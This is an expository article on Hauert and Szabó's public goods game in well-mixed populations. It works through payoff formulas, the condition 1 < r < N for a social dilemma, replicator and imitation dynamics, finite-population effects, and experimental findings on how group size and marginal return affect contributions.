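# Hauert and Szabó's public goods game in well-mixed populations: group size, interest rate, voluntary participation and punishment

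## What is the public goods game, and what do group size and interest rate mean in it?

The public goods game is a model of a shared project that benefits everyone in a group, including members who contributed nothing. Each member may contribute to a common pool, the pool grows by a fixed factor, and every member receives an equal share. Economists run the game in laboratories, with real money, to see how much people contribute when they could benefit from others' contributions without making their own. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how behaviours spread or die out in a population depending on their payoffs, use a simpler version to ask whether contributing can last. Hauert's online tutorial *Public goods games* (2005) gives alarm calls and group defence as animal examples, and health insurance and public transport as human ones.

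### The laboratory game

*Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) introduces its model with the standard illustration. An experimenter gives each of six players $10. They may put some or all of it into a common pool, and the experimenter triples the total and divides it equally among all six, whether or not they contributed.

If all six pay in their full $10, the pool of $60 becomes $180 and each player leaves with $30. If nobody pays, each leaves with the original $10. If five pay and one holds back, the pool of $50 becomes $150 and each player's share is $25. The five contributors leave with that $25, while the sixth, who also kept the original $10, leaves with $35.

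The sixth player made $5 more by holding back than by paying ($35 against $30), and each of the other five got $5 less. Holding back also earns a player $5 more when nobody else pays. A lone payer's $10 becomes $30 for the group, but the payer gets only $5 of it, where keeping the money would have left $10. Whatever the others do, each dollar in the pool returns 50 cents to the person who put it there, because the experimenter triples it and then splits it six ways. Paying nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does best against every possible choice by the others. If all six players follow it, each ends up with $10, which is $20 less than if they had all paid.

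In experiments, people contribute more than theory predicts. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, a survey of the experiments, describes a similar game in which four students hold $5 each and the experimenter doubles the pool. A contributed dollar again returns 50 cents to the student who gave it, so theory predicts that no one will contribute. Ledyard reports that the group usually contributes $8 to $12 of its $20. Some students give everything, some give nothing and others give part of their money. Contributions tend to fall when the same people play several rounds, and Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, write that people eventually stop contributing. The dominant strategy therefore predicts behavior better in later rounds than in the first.

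### Payoffs for cooperators and defectors

Laboratory players can contribute any amount up to their endowment. For the evolutionary version, Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, cut the choice down to two levels, a fixed contribution or nothing. A player who contributes is a cooperator and one who does not is a defector. In the notation of the 2004 survey by Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, their payoffs are

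P_D = r·c·n_C / N

P_C = P_D − c

Here N is the number of players in the group, n_C is the number of cooperators among them, c is the amount each cooperator contributes, and r is the factor by which the pool grows. P_D is a defector's payoff and P_C is a cooperator's. The enlarged pool is worth r·c·n_C, and dividing by N gives one player's share. Many papers set c to 1, which changes only the unit in which payoffs are measured.

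With c = $10, r = 3, N = 6 and five cooperators, the formulas give P_D = $25 and P_C = $15. These are changes from the starting $10, so adding it back gives the $35 and $25 in the laboratory example.

The second formula compares two people in the same group, where the defector always finishes ahead by the whole contribution c, regardless of r and N. Someone deciding whether to cooperate faces a different comparison, because n_C includes the player's own contribution. Switching from cooperation to defection saves c but also reduces the player's share by r·c/N, so the net gain is c(1 − r/N). In the laboratory game that is $10 − $5 = $5, although the defector finishes $10 ahead of the others. This net gain, which depends on r and N, determines whether the game is a social dilemma.

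With two players the game is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, the classic two-person game in which each side does better by defecting although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Hauert and Szabó show that the link extends to larger groups. Suppose each cooperator plays a separate two-person game with every other member, giving that member a benefit b at a personal cost k. The payoffs match those of the public goods game exactly if

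b = r·c/N and k = (N − r)·c / (N(N − 1)).

In the six-player example, b is $5 and k is $1. Each of the other five players gains $5 from a contribution, which costs the contributor $1 per player, or $5 in total. This matches the earlier arithmetic.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this equivalence goes. In their review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) stress that group games do not in general reduce to sums of two-person games, and they use the linear game with three players to illustrate this. Their claim seems too strong for that example, since Hauert and Szabó's conversion reproduces its payoffs. But b and k both depend on N, so the conversion must be redone for each group size. When players may stay out, the number of participants varies from game to game, so no single two-person game can represent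 the group game.

### Interest rate, group size and marginal return

The factor r, which multiplies the common pool, has several names. Hauert and colleagues call it the "interest rate on the common pool" in their 2001 report, Hauert and Szabó call it the "multiplication factor", and Perc and colleagues call it the "synergy factor". "Interest rate" is the most likely of these to mislead, because r includes the original contributions as well as the gain. At r = 1 the players get back, in equal shares, only what they jointly put in, so the interest is zero. An r of 1.05 corresponds to ordinary interest of 5 per cent, and an r of 3, which triples the pool, corresponds to 200 per cent.

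Group size N sets how many people can contribute, and so how large the pool can become, as well as how many people share each contribution. If everyone cooperates, these two effects cancel and each player gains (r − 1)c whatever the group size. They do not cancel for a single contributor, who gets back a smaller part of their own contribution in a larger group.

Experimental economists therefore tend to report r/N directly, as the marginal per capita return. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) gave subjects tokens to divide between a private account and a group account. They defined the marginal per capita return as the benefit a person gets from moving one token into the group account, divided by what that token would have earned in the private account. The six-player game with a tripled pool and Ledyard's four-player game with a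 doubled pool both have a marginal return of 0.5, so a selfish player has the same reason to hold back in either. However, full cooperation triples the players' money in the first game and only doubles it in the second.

Researchers who report r/N and those who report r mean different things by enlarging a group while holding "everything else" fixed. Isaac and colleagues ran groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 at marginal returns of 0.30 and 0.75. The first two columns of figures below give the interest rates for those settings, and the last column gives the marginal return at each group size if r stayed at 3.

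| Group size N | r when r/N = 0.30 | r when r/N = 0.75 | r/N when r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 12 | 30 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 30 | 75 | 0.03 |

To keep the marginal return, r/N, at 0.30, the experimenters had to make the group account 25 times as productive for 100 people as for 4. Raising N this way leaves each player's incentive to contribute unchanged but makes full cooperation far more valuable. Theorists who raise N while holding r fixed weaken that incentive. Two studies of "larger groups" may therefore be varying different things, and they can find opposite effects without contradicting each other.

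### Random groups and imitation

The payoff formulas cover one group playing once. To say anything about evolution, a model also needs a rule for who plays with whom and a rule for how behaviour changes. The simplest answer to the first is a well-mixed population, in which, as Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, puts it, every individual can interact with every other. Chance alone decides who joins a group. If a share x of a very large population cooperates, the number of cooperators among a player's N − 1 partners follows a binomial distribution: the probability of meeting exactly j of them is

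C(N − 1, j) · x^j · (1 − x)^(N−1−j),

where C(N − 1, j) counts the ways to pick j people out of N − 1. On average a player meets (N − 1)x cooperators, and this holds for cooperators and defectors alike.

Perc and colleagues point out that the well-mixed assumption covers learning as well as play, since players also choose at random whom to imitate. Together, the two kinds of randomness rule out most of the usual explanations of cooperation. According to Hauert and colleagues' 2001 report, kin selection, group selection and reciprocal altruism all work because cooperators can direct their help towards particular partners. They cannot do this in a well-mixed population, where neighbours and relatives are no more likely than anyone else to share a group.

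Under the second rule, players in the 2001 report copy one another. Fontanari describes a version for a population of M individuals. At each step, two players are chosen at random, one to reconsider their strategy and the other as a model. The two have normally played in different groups. The first player changes nothing unless the model earned more, in which case they adopt the model's strategy with a probability equal to the difference between the two payoffs divided by the largest difference the game allows.

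In the six-player game, the largest possible lead is $30, between a defector among five cooperators (who gains $25) and a cooperator among five defectors (who loses $5). If a cooperator gained $5 in a group with three cooperators, and the model gained $20 by defecting in a group with four, the model's lead is $15. This is half the maximum, so the cooperator switches with probability one half. A defector can also copy a cooperator. If the defector gained $5 in a group with one cooperator, and the model gained $20 in a fully cooperative group, the defector switches to cooperation, again with probability one half.

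The population as a whole moves according to the balance between these two flows. A reconsidering cooperator paired with a defecting model is exactly as common as the reverse, each having probability x(1 − x). Because the chance of copying is proportional to the lead, the occasions on which defectors are ahead and those on which cooperators are ahead offset each other dollar for dollar, and only the difference between the average payoffs remains. In a very large population this gives

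dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D) / Δ,

where P_C and P_D now stand for averages over all the groups a player might land in, and Δ is the largest possible lead. Apart from Δ, which affects only the speed, this is the replicator equation. For any number of strategies it reads

dx_i/dt = x_i(P_i − P̄),

where x_i is the population share of strategy i, P_i its average payoff and P̄ the average payoff in the whole population. A strategy that earns more than the population average gains ground, and one that earns less loses it.

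Suppose half the population cooperates in the six-player game. A player then meets 2.5 cooperators on average among the other five, so a defector gains $12.50 and a cooperator $7.50. The gap is $5 rather than $10 because cooperators get back $5 of the $10 they contribute. With Δ = $30, the cooperators' share of the population falls at a rate of about four percentage points per unit of time, during which each player gets, on average, one chance to reconsider.

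Fontanari describes the proof as elementary and not rigorous, but it uses weaker assumptions than one Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert published in 2005. In the earlier proof, players compared payoffs averaged over many games and sometimes copied people who were doing worse. In Fontanari's, each player sees a single result and copies only players who did better. The argument requires the chance of copying to be proportional to the lead in payoff. If it is a curved function of the lead, the offsetting fails and a different equation results. This matters when comparing papers, because Hauert and Szabó use proportional copying on their lattices, while their companion article, *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, uses a curved rule that lets players occasionally copy a worse performer.

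Schlag, in *A Bounded Rational Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits*, looked for simple rules that raise a person's expected payoff whatever the odds, when that person remembers little and can observe one other individual. Proportional imitation was the best of these rules. The result applies to choices with uncertain payoffs, such as slot machines, where an option does not become worse because others choose it. In a public goods game, others' choices can make an option worse, so a rule that is sensible for each learner may still leave the whole population poorer. Traulsen and Hauert's *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) also gives the equation a biological reading, in which individuals reproduce at a rate proportional to their payoff and offspring inherit the strategy. On either reading, a strategy that nobody uses cannot reappear by itself, since there is no one to copy or inherit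 it from.

### Where the model comes from

The 2001 report traces the underlying problem to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755. A stag hunt succeeds only if a group of hunters works together, yet each hunter would do better to skip the work and still share the meal. Rousseau's hunters could also hunt a hare alone, which inspired the voluntary version of the game. (Game theorists now use "stag hunt" for a different model.) Hauert and Szabó took their rule for extending the prisoner's dilemma to many players from Robyn Dawes's 1980 review of social dilemmas. They cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1988 study of reciprocity in sizeable groups for the difficulty of sustaining cooperation as groups grow.

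Christoph Hauert, Silvia De Monte, Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund analysed the game in well-mixed populations. They circulated the analysis in the 2001 report and published it in 2002 as *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games*. In their 2003 paper in *Complexity*, Hauert and Szabó define the same game but study it mainly on lattices, where players meet only their neighbours. They take the results for random groups from the 2002 analysis and compare their simulations with them.

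## When is the game a social dilemma, and where does evolution then lead?

Robyn Dawes defined social dilemmas by two conditions in *Social dilemmas* (1980). Each individual earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. The public goods game meets both conditions when the interest rate r is between 1 and the group size N. In a large well-mixed population, imitation then drives contributions to zero.

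### The condition 1 < r < N

Contributing has a net cost of c(1 − r/N), however many of the player's partners contribute. If r < N, this cost is positive, so defection is the dominant strategy and the game meets the first part of Dawes's definition. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) shows that the game has a single sharp threshold, at r = N, because the return on a contribution does not depend on the number of contributors.

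The second part requires r > 1, because each player earns (r − 1)c under full cooperation and 0 under full defection. Each contribution costs c and adds r·c to the group's income, so when r > 1 it makes the group richer by (r − 1)c even if nobody else contributes. When r < 1, a contribution makes both the contributor and the group poorer, so there is no dilemma because holding back is best for both.

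In a group of five with r = 3 and c = 1, each player gets back 0.6 of the unit they contribute, so they lose 0.4 by contributing. But if all five contribute, each gains 2. A group of this size faces a social dilemma at any r between 1 and 5.

Modellers usually choose r to fall in this range. Sasaki and Uchida (2012), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, assume r < N to "adhere to the spirit of the tragedy of the commons". Determining whether a real shared project meets this condition requires evidence from outside the model.

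### How fast cooperators disappear

In a very large population with a share x of cooperators, every player meets (N − 1)x cooperators on average. The average payoffs are then

P_D = r·c·(N − 1)x/N

P_C = P_D − c(1 − r/N).

Putting the difference into the replicator equation, with ẋ as shorthand for dx/dt, gives

ẋ = −c(1 − r/N)·x(1 − x).

When r < N, the right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators decline from any starting share below 100%. No critical mass of cooperators can reverse the decline, because their disadvantage is the same whether they are common or rare. A population of only cooperators stays that way only because it has no defector to copy, and a single defector is enough to start the decline.

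The mean payoff in the population is x·P_C + (1 − x)·P_D. Substituting the two averages gives

c·x·[r(N − 1)/N − 1 + r/N] = (r − 1)c·x.

Average income is proportional to the share of cooperators. Players copy those who earn more than they do, so average income keeps falling until it reaches zero.

The equation has an exact solution, which Traulsen and Hauert give for the two-player case in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. The easiest way to reach it is through the ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x). The logarithm of this ratio changes at the constant rate −c(1 − r/N), so the ratio itself shrinks exponentially:

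x(t)/(1 − x(t)) = [x(0)/(1 − x(0))]·e^(−c(1 − r/N)t).

For the five players with r = 3 and c = 1, the ratio of cooperators to defectors decays exponentially at a rate of 0.4. When cooperators fall from 90% to 10% of the population, this ratio drops from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. Since ln 81 is about 4.4, the fall takes about 4.4/0.4 = 11 time units. Over that time the mean payoff drops from 1.8 to 0.2.

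These time units come from the plain replicator equation. Under proportional imitation, the speed also depends on the largest possible payoff difference. Here that is 2.8, the difference between a defector among four cooperators, who earns 2.4, and a lone cooperator, who loses 0.4. The same fall then takes about 31 units, which gives each player about 31 chances to reconsider.

When r is between 1 and N, raising it slows the decline in cooperation but doesn't change where it ends. In the plain equation, the fall from 90% to 10% cooperators takes about 6 units of time at r = 1.5 and 44 at r = 4.5. A population observed for a short time at r = 4.5 could easily look stable.

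The speed also depends on how people learn. In their 2004 survey, Hauert and colleagues describe an "imitate the better" rule, under which a player copies any other player who earns more, however small the lead. If players compare average payoffs, the fall then takes 4.4 units at every r below N. Under their "best reply" rule, players switch to whatever pays best at the moment, which here is defection. In *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, Hauert and McAvoy (2024) derive the equation for a curved imitation rule and for a biological model of births and deaths. In both, the direction of change depends only on which strategy has the higher average payoff. All of these rules therefore lead to universal defection when r < N.

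Mistakes and experiments can keep a few cooperators in the population. Hauert and McAvoy add a small rate μ at which individuals switch strategy at random. In their weak-selection equation, with a payoff gap of 0.4 and μ = 0.01, the population settles at about 2.5% cooperators, who have switched to cooperation at random and not yet switched back.

### When the interest rate reaches or exceeds the group size

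At r = N, a player's own contribution returns to that player in full. The net cost of contributing is therefore zero, so the replicator equation reduces to ẋ = 0 and every mixture of cooperators and defectors is an equilibrium. The mean payoff still depends on the mixture. With five players, r = 5 and c = 1, it ranges from 0 when no one cooperates to 4 when everyone does.

In a finite population, chance does move it. When two strategies earn the same on average, their numbers drift at random until one of them has taken over. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* gives the odds: a strategy's chance of taking over equals its current share. Thirty cooperators in a population of 100 would end up as the whole population 30% of the time. (In a finite population, exact neutrality requires an r slightly above N, for reasons that come up below.)

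Above r = N, ẋ changes sign and cooperators take over from any starting share above zero. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) treats r = N as the point where a well-mixed population switches from defection to cooperation. With five players and r = 6, cooperators take about 22 time units to rise from 10% to 90%. Traulsen and Hauert describe cooperation when r > N as evolving as a by-product. Players contribute because it raises their own payoff, and the others benefit as a side effect.

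Defectors still earn more than the cooperators in their own group, but above r = N every dollar a player invests has a positive net return. Hauert and Szabó therefore call the dilemma "relaxed" in this range. The table gives a player's payoff in a group of five with c = 1, for one interest rate below the group size and one above it.

| Partners who contribute | r = 3, player contributes | r = 3, player holds back | r = 6, player contributes | r = 6, player holds back |
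|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Each row shows what a player earns by contributing and what the same player would earn by holding back. At r = 3, holding back always earns 0.4 more, and at r = 6, contributing always earns 0.2 more.

Defectors have one more contributing partner than the contributors in their group, so their payoff is one row further down. At r = 6, a contributor with two contributing partners earns 2.6, while the two defectors in that group have three contributing partners and earn 3.6. The defectors' lead of 1 equals the whole contribution c. At r = 3, the contributor earns 0.8 and the defectors earn 1.8, so the lead is again 1.

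Suppose the contributor at r = 6 resents this and stops contributing. The player's payoff falls from 2.6 to 2.4, and each of the other four players loses 1.2. The player now earns as much as the defectors and more than the remaining contributors. Hauert and McAvoy call such a switch an act of spite, since the player accepts a loss to inflict a larger one on everyone else.

The two comparisons differ by a fixed amount:

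c = c(1 − r/N) + r·c/N.

The left side is a defector's lead over the contributors in the same group. The right side adds the defector's own gain from holding back to the loss this causes each other member. At r = 3, the defector gains 0.4 and each other member loses 0.6, which gives a lead of 1. At r = 6, the lead is still 1, but the defector loses 0.2 and each other member loses 1.2. A lead over group-mates therefore doesn't show that defecting raises the defector's own payoff.

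At r = 6, cooperators can spread even though they earn less than the defectors in every mixed group. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. The replicator equation compares payoffs averaged over all groups, and cooperators are on average in groups with more cooperators. Both types have (N − 1)x cooperating partners on average, but a cooperator's group also contains the cooperator. Its own contribution returns r·c/N to it, or 1.2 at r = 6, which is more than the 1 it contributed.

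The result depends on players considering others outside their own group when they choose whom to copy. Within a group, defectors always earn c more than cooperators, so if players compared themselves only with group-mates, cooperation would decline at every interest rate.

### The prisoner's dilemma inside the group game

Hauert and Szabó's conversion of the public goods game into two-person games follows from the same split. In a group with n_C cooperators, a defector earns n_C·b from the pairwise games, which matches the public goods payoff when b = r·c/N. A cooperator receives b from only n_C − 1 others and loses k by helping each of its N − 1 partners, so it earns b + (N − 1)k less than a defector. In the public goods game this difference is c, so k must be (N − r)c/(N(N − 1)). Neither b nor k depends on n_C, so one group game gives each player the same payoff as N − 1 pairwise games,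 whatever the others choose.

With N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the benefit is 0.6 and the cost is 0.1. In a group with three cooperators, a defector receives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A cooperator receives 2 × 0.6 from the other two cooperators and pays 4 × 0.1, which leaves 0.8. Both match the table. If all five cooperate, each gains 0.5 from each of four games, for a total of 2, which equals (r − 1)c.

A pairwise game of this kind is a prisoner's dilemma when b > k > 0. The cost k is positive exactly when r < N, and b > k becomes r(N − 1) > N − r, which simplifies to r > 1. In terms of the group game, the prisoner's dilemma condition is therefore 1 < r < N. At r = 6 in a group of five, k is −0.05, so helping a partner earns the helper a little and nobody has a reason to refuse.

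Hauert and McAvoy limit the equivalence to well-mixed populations, which have no structure. On a network, two members of the same group may have no direct link, so they may be unable to play the pairwise games that would replace the group game.

### A finite population raises the threshold

The threshold r = N assumes a population so large that removing one person from it makes no difference. In a population of M players, X of them cooperators, it does make a difference, because nobody can be their own partner. A cooperator draws partners from M − 1 others, of whom X − 1 cooperate. A defector also draws from M − 1 others, but X of them cooperate. The average numbers of cooperating partners are

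(N − 1)(X − 1)/(M − 1) for a cooperator and

(N − 1)X/(M − 1) for a defector.

A cooperator therefore has (N − 1)/(M − 1) fewer cooperating partners on average. Each missing partner would have been worth r·c/N. Subtracting this loss from the return on the cooperator's own contribution gives

P_C − P_D = r·c/N − c − (r·c/N)·(N − 1)/(M − 1)

= −c·[1 − r(M − N)/(N(M − 1))].

The difference is zero at

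r = N(M − 1)/(M − N).

For groups of five in a population of 100, the threshold is 5 × 99/95, or about 5.2. It is 9 in a population of 10, about 6.3 in a population of 20, and 5.02 in a population of 1,000, so the correction matters mainly when a group makes up a large part of the population. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, obtain the same payoff difference by summing over every possible group. Hauert and McAvoy also consider a scheme in which each individual hosts a game and invites N − 1 others, which multiplies all average payoffs by N but does not change the threshold.

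In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008) solve the formula for the population size at which a given interest rate is neutral. With groups of 10 and r = 12, that size is 55. Selection favours defectors in smaller populations and cooperators in larger ones, even though the rules of the game are the same.

This correction does not matter to a player who simply wants the highest payoff, because contributing raises their own income whenever r > N, whatever the size of the population. When r is between N and N(M − 1)/(M − N), such a player contributes, but imitation favours defection. For groups of five in a population of 100, this range is 5 to 5.2.

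This gap is widest when the group is the whole population (M = N), because the denominator M − N is then zero and the threshold is infinite. Everyone plays in the same group, so players can only imitate group-mates, and a defector always earns exactly c more than a cooperator. Pacheco and colleagues conclude that cooperators then have no chance at any interest rate, and they trace this "spite" effect to 1970 work by the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Hauert and McAvoy call the outcome paradoxical, since withholding a contribution lowers a player's own payoff when r > N and still spreads. For example, a town where everyone shares a single project and copies whoever is doing best could lose that project even though each contributor gains from contributing.

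In a finite population, a disadvantaged strategy can also take over by luck. Traulsen and Hauert give a formula for the chance that a few individuals do so under the curved imitation rule when the payoff gap is constant, as it is here. In this rule, a number w sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. For N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and M = 100, cooperators earn 0.42 less than defectors on average. With w = 0.1, a single defector takes over a population of cooperators about 4% of the time, and a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors about 0.06% of the time. With no payoff difference, either would take over 1% of the time.

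If random switches are rare enough for each invasion to finish before the next one starts, the population spends nearly all its time in states where either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. The ratio of the two takeover chances determines how much time it spends in each. Everyone cooperates about 1.5% of the time at w = 0.1, and about 40% of the time at w = 0.01, where payoffs barely affect copying. A simulation with a small population and weak selection can therefore show a good deal of cooperation even when cooperating has no advantage.

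Nguyen and colleagues use the payoff gap to calculate the reward an outside institution would have to give each cooperator. In this example, a reward of 0.42 cancels cooperators' disadvantage and makes the two uniform states equally common. For the whole population to be cooperators 90% of the time at w = 0.1, the reward must be about 0.65, because it also has to outweigh chance.

### When contributors get nothing back

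The threshold at r = N exists only because contributors receive a share of their own contribution. In the others-only variant they do not. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010), in *Social Control and the Social Contract*, define it as a game in which each contribution c, multiplied by r, goes in equal parts to the other N − 1 players. The payoffs in a group with n_C cooperators are

P_D = r·c·n_C/(N − 1)

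P_C = r·c·(n_C − 1)/(N − 1) − c.

Suppose that j of a player's N − 1 partners contribute. The player receives r·c·j/(N − 1) from them whether or not they contribute themselves, and pays c only if they do. Defecting therefore leaves the player better off by c, whatever the values of r, N and j. Yet everyone earns (r − 1)c if all contribute and 0 if all defect, so the game is a social dilemma for every r above 1, even when r is far above the group size.

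Yamagishi used this rule in laboratory experiments in the 1980s because he wanted to learn about large groups but could seat only a few people at a time. In a large group, the part of a contribution that returns to its owner is usually negligible, and the others-only rule reproduces that feature with a handful of players. In the standard game, cooperation may survive because some groups are small enough for players to earn more by contributing. Theorists value the others-only rule because it removes that possibility.

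In a large population the dynamics become

ẋ = −c·x(1 − x),

and the mean payoff is (r − 1)c·x, as before. Neither r nor N affects how fast cooperators disappear. With c = 1 they fall from 90% to 10% in about 4.4 time units, compared with 11 in the standard game with N = 5 and r = 3.

A finite population makes matters slightly worse for them. Multiplying the average number of cooperating partners by what each one provides, r·c/(N − 1), gives Sigmund and colleagues' averages:

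P_C = r·c·(X − 1)/(M − 1) − c

P_D = r·c·X/(M − 1).

Group size cancels, leaving P_C − P_D = −c·[1 + r/(M − 1)]. This difference is negative at every positive r, so cooperators earn less than defectors whatever the interest rate. Raising r widens the gap because defectors have one more potential benefactor in the population than cooperators do.

The standard game can also be rewritten as an others-only game. A contributor in the standard game gets r·c/N back at once, so the true sacrifice is c(1 − r/N), and each of the other players receives r·c/N. Dividing the total that the others receive by the sacrifice gives an effective interest rate of

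r(N − 1)/(N − r).

For N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the sacrifice is 0.4 and the effective rate is 6, which is also the ratio of b to k in the pairwise version. Five people playing the standard game with a tripled pool therefore face the same incentives as five people playing an others-only game in which each contribution is 0.4 and is multiplied by six.

*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* claims that the donation game, in which givers get nothing back from their own gift, is a stronger dilemma than the public goods game. This is true when the two games have the same contribution and multiplier, because the giver then sacrifices more in the donation game. The claim is consistent with the exact equivalence that Hauert and Szabó found, because their conversion adjusts the cost and benefit to account for the share that contributors get back.

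## What does a larger group change, in theory and in experiments?

The type of good determines whether the interest rate r or the marginal return r/N stays the same when a public goods game gains players. If neighbours invest in a business that triples their money and split the proceeds, adding partners leaves r at 3 but divides the return on each contribution among more people, so r/N falls. A street lamp lights the road for a new resident without dimming it for the others. Each contribution still benefits everyone as much as before, so r/N stays the same and r rises.

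Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups struggle to provide collective goods because each member gains so little from their own contribution. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, point out that his argument depends on small marginal returns, which often come with large groups, rather than on group size itself.

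### Two ways to enlarge a group

The table gives the net cost of contributing, 1 − r/N, and each player's gain from full cooperation, r − 1, when c = 1.

| Group size N | Net cost, r = 3 | Gain, r = 3 | r when r/N = 0.6 | Net cost, r/N = 0.6 | Gain, r/N = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 2 | 30 | 0.4 | 29 |

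At r/N = 0.6, the gain from full cooperation grows almost fifteenfold, from 2 to 29, between 5 and 50 players. The basic model still predicts zero contributions in every case because r is below N, so only the speed of the decline can differ. At r = 3, the fall from 90% to 10% cooperators takes about 18 time units in groups of 4, 6 in groups of 10 and 5 in groups of 50. At r/N = 0.6, it takes 11 units at every group size, so the larger gain does not slow the decline.

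If people contribute more in large groups than in small ones, or less, the reason must therefore lie outside this model. (Group size can affect the model's outcome once players may stay out, fine one another or meet only their neighbours. On Hauert and Szabó's lattices, cooperators need an r of about 2.4 to survive in groups of five and about 3.3 in groups of nine.)

### What people do in the compulsory game

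Weimann and colleagues ran the game with more than 5,000 students, linking laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play together. Each player received €1.20 in each of ten rounds and learned the group's average contribution after every round. In groups of eight with a marginal return of 0.25, players contributed 42% of their money in the first round and 13% in the last. Across thirteen combinations of group size and marginal return, first-round contributions ranged from 25% to 42% and last-round contributions from 3% to 18%.

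Contributions therefore fall over time, nearly to zero where the marginal return is very low, but Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund's remark that people eventually stop contributing is too strong as a general description. In the 100-person groups that Isaac and colleagues studied, 35–40% of players gave nothing in the tenth round, but 15–20% still gave everything. Hauert and Szabó write of people's "surprisingly high and abiding readiness to cooperate".

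More rounds do not reliably bring contributions to zero either. Isaac and colleagues had groups of ten play 40 or 60 rounds at a marginal return of 0.30. Average contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8% in two 40-round games and from 51% to 19% in a 60-round game, although the players in the 60-round game had already played one of the 40-round games and at least two shorter ones.

By rounds 8 to 10, contributions had also fallen further in ten-round games than in the 40- and 60-round games. If players were simply learning that defection earns more, the decline should depend on the number of rounds already played, not the number remaining. Isaac and colleagues suggest that some people contribute early to encourage others, which makes less sense as the end approaches. Three long games with overlapping players are thin evidence for this explanation, but they do count against using the replicator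 equation to explain the laboratory decline, because that equation assumes players don't look ahead.

A higher marginal return generally raises contributions, but the size of the effect varies. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared returns of 0.30 and 0.75 in groups of 4 and 10 and found less free riding at the higher return. According to Weimann and colleagues, Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007) found that raising the return from 0.30 to 0.50 in groups of four made a large difference, while raising it further to 0.75 made a small one. In groups of 40 and 100, Isaac and colleagues saw no difference between returns of 0.30 and 0.75, but contributions in groups of 40 fell sharply when they cut the return to 0.03.

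Contributions have more room to rise when returns are very small. When Weimann and colleagues raised the marginal return from 0.02 to 0.04, average contributions over the ten rounds rose from 11% to 20% in groups of 60 and from 13% to 23% in groups of 100. The change reduced a contributor's loss only from 98 to 96 cents per euro contributed, but it doubled the interest rate, from 1.2 to 2.4 in groups of 60 and from 2 to 4 in groups of 100.

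### More people at the same marginal return

Most group-size experiments hold r/N fixed, so full cooperation is worth more in the larger groups. The usual result is either no effect or a positive one. Isaac and Walker's comparison of 4 and 10 players gave no statistically reliable difference, although the groups of 10 tended to give slightly more. (Weimann and colleagues describe the same data as showing a very strong size effect at 0.30. The later summary by Isaac, Walker and Williams does not support that reading.)

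Isaac and colleagues then tested groups of up to 100 players. At a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference.

Differences in attendance may explain part of the first result. To afford such large groups, the experimenters gave most participants extra course credit instead of cash and spread the ten rounds over several weeks. They counted anyone who missed a round as giving nothing. In the later rounds, about 35–45% of decisions were missing in the 100-person groups, compared with up to 60% in groups of four at the low return. Attendance is unlikely to explain all of the gap, because three 40-person games played for cash, each in one sitting, produced even higher contributions than the extra-credit games with the same group size and return.

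In *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) put 1,110 people from the general population in groups of 10, 40 or 100, also at a return of 0.30. Compared with groups of 10, efficiency was 6% higher in groups of 40 and 10% higher in groups of 100. The difference appeared as the rounds went on and came from contributors giving more, not from fewer people giving nothing.

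The largest gap between small and large groups comes from a one-round game. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, gave online workers 10 cents each and set the marginal return at 0.5. Players gave 39% of their money in groups of four and 69% in groups of forty. The share who gave nothing fell from 48% to 21%, while the share who gave everything rose from about 30% to 61%. Only 128 people took part and the stakes were tiny, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size.

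Weimann and colleagues also found higher average contributions in larger groups, though the differences were smaller. At a return of 0.04, contributions averaged 10% in groups of 30, 16% in groups of 40, 20% in groups of 60 and 23% in groups of 100. Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found a modest positive effect of group size, which Barcelo and Capraro report as significant only at the 10% level.

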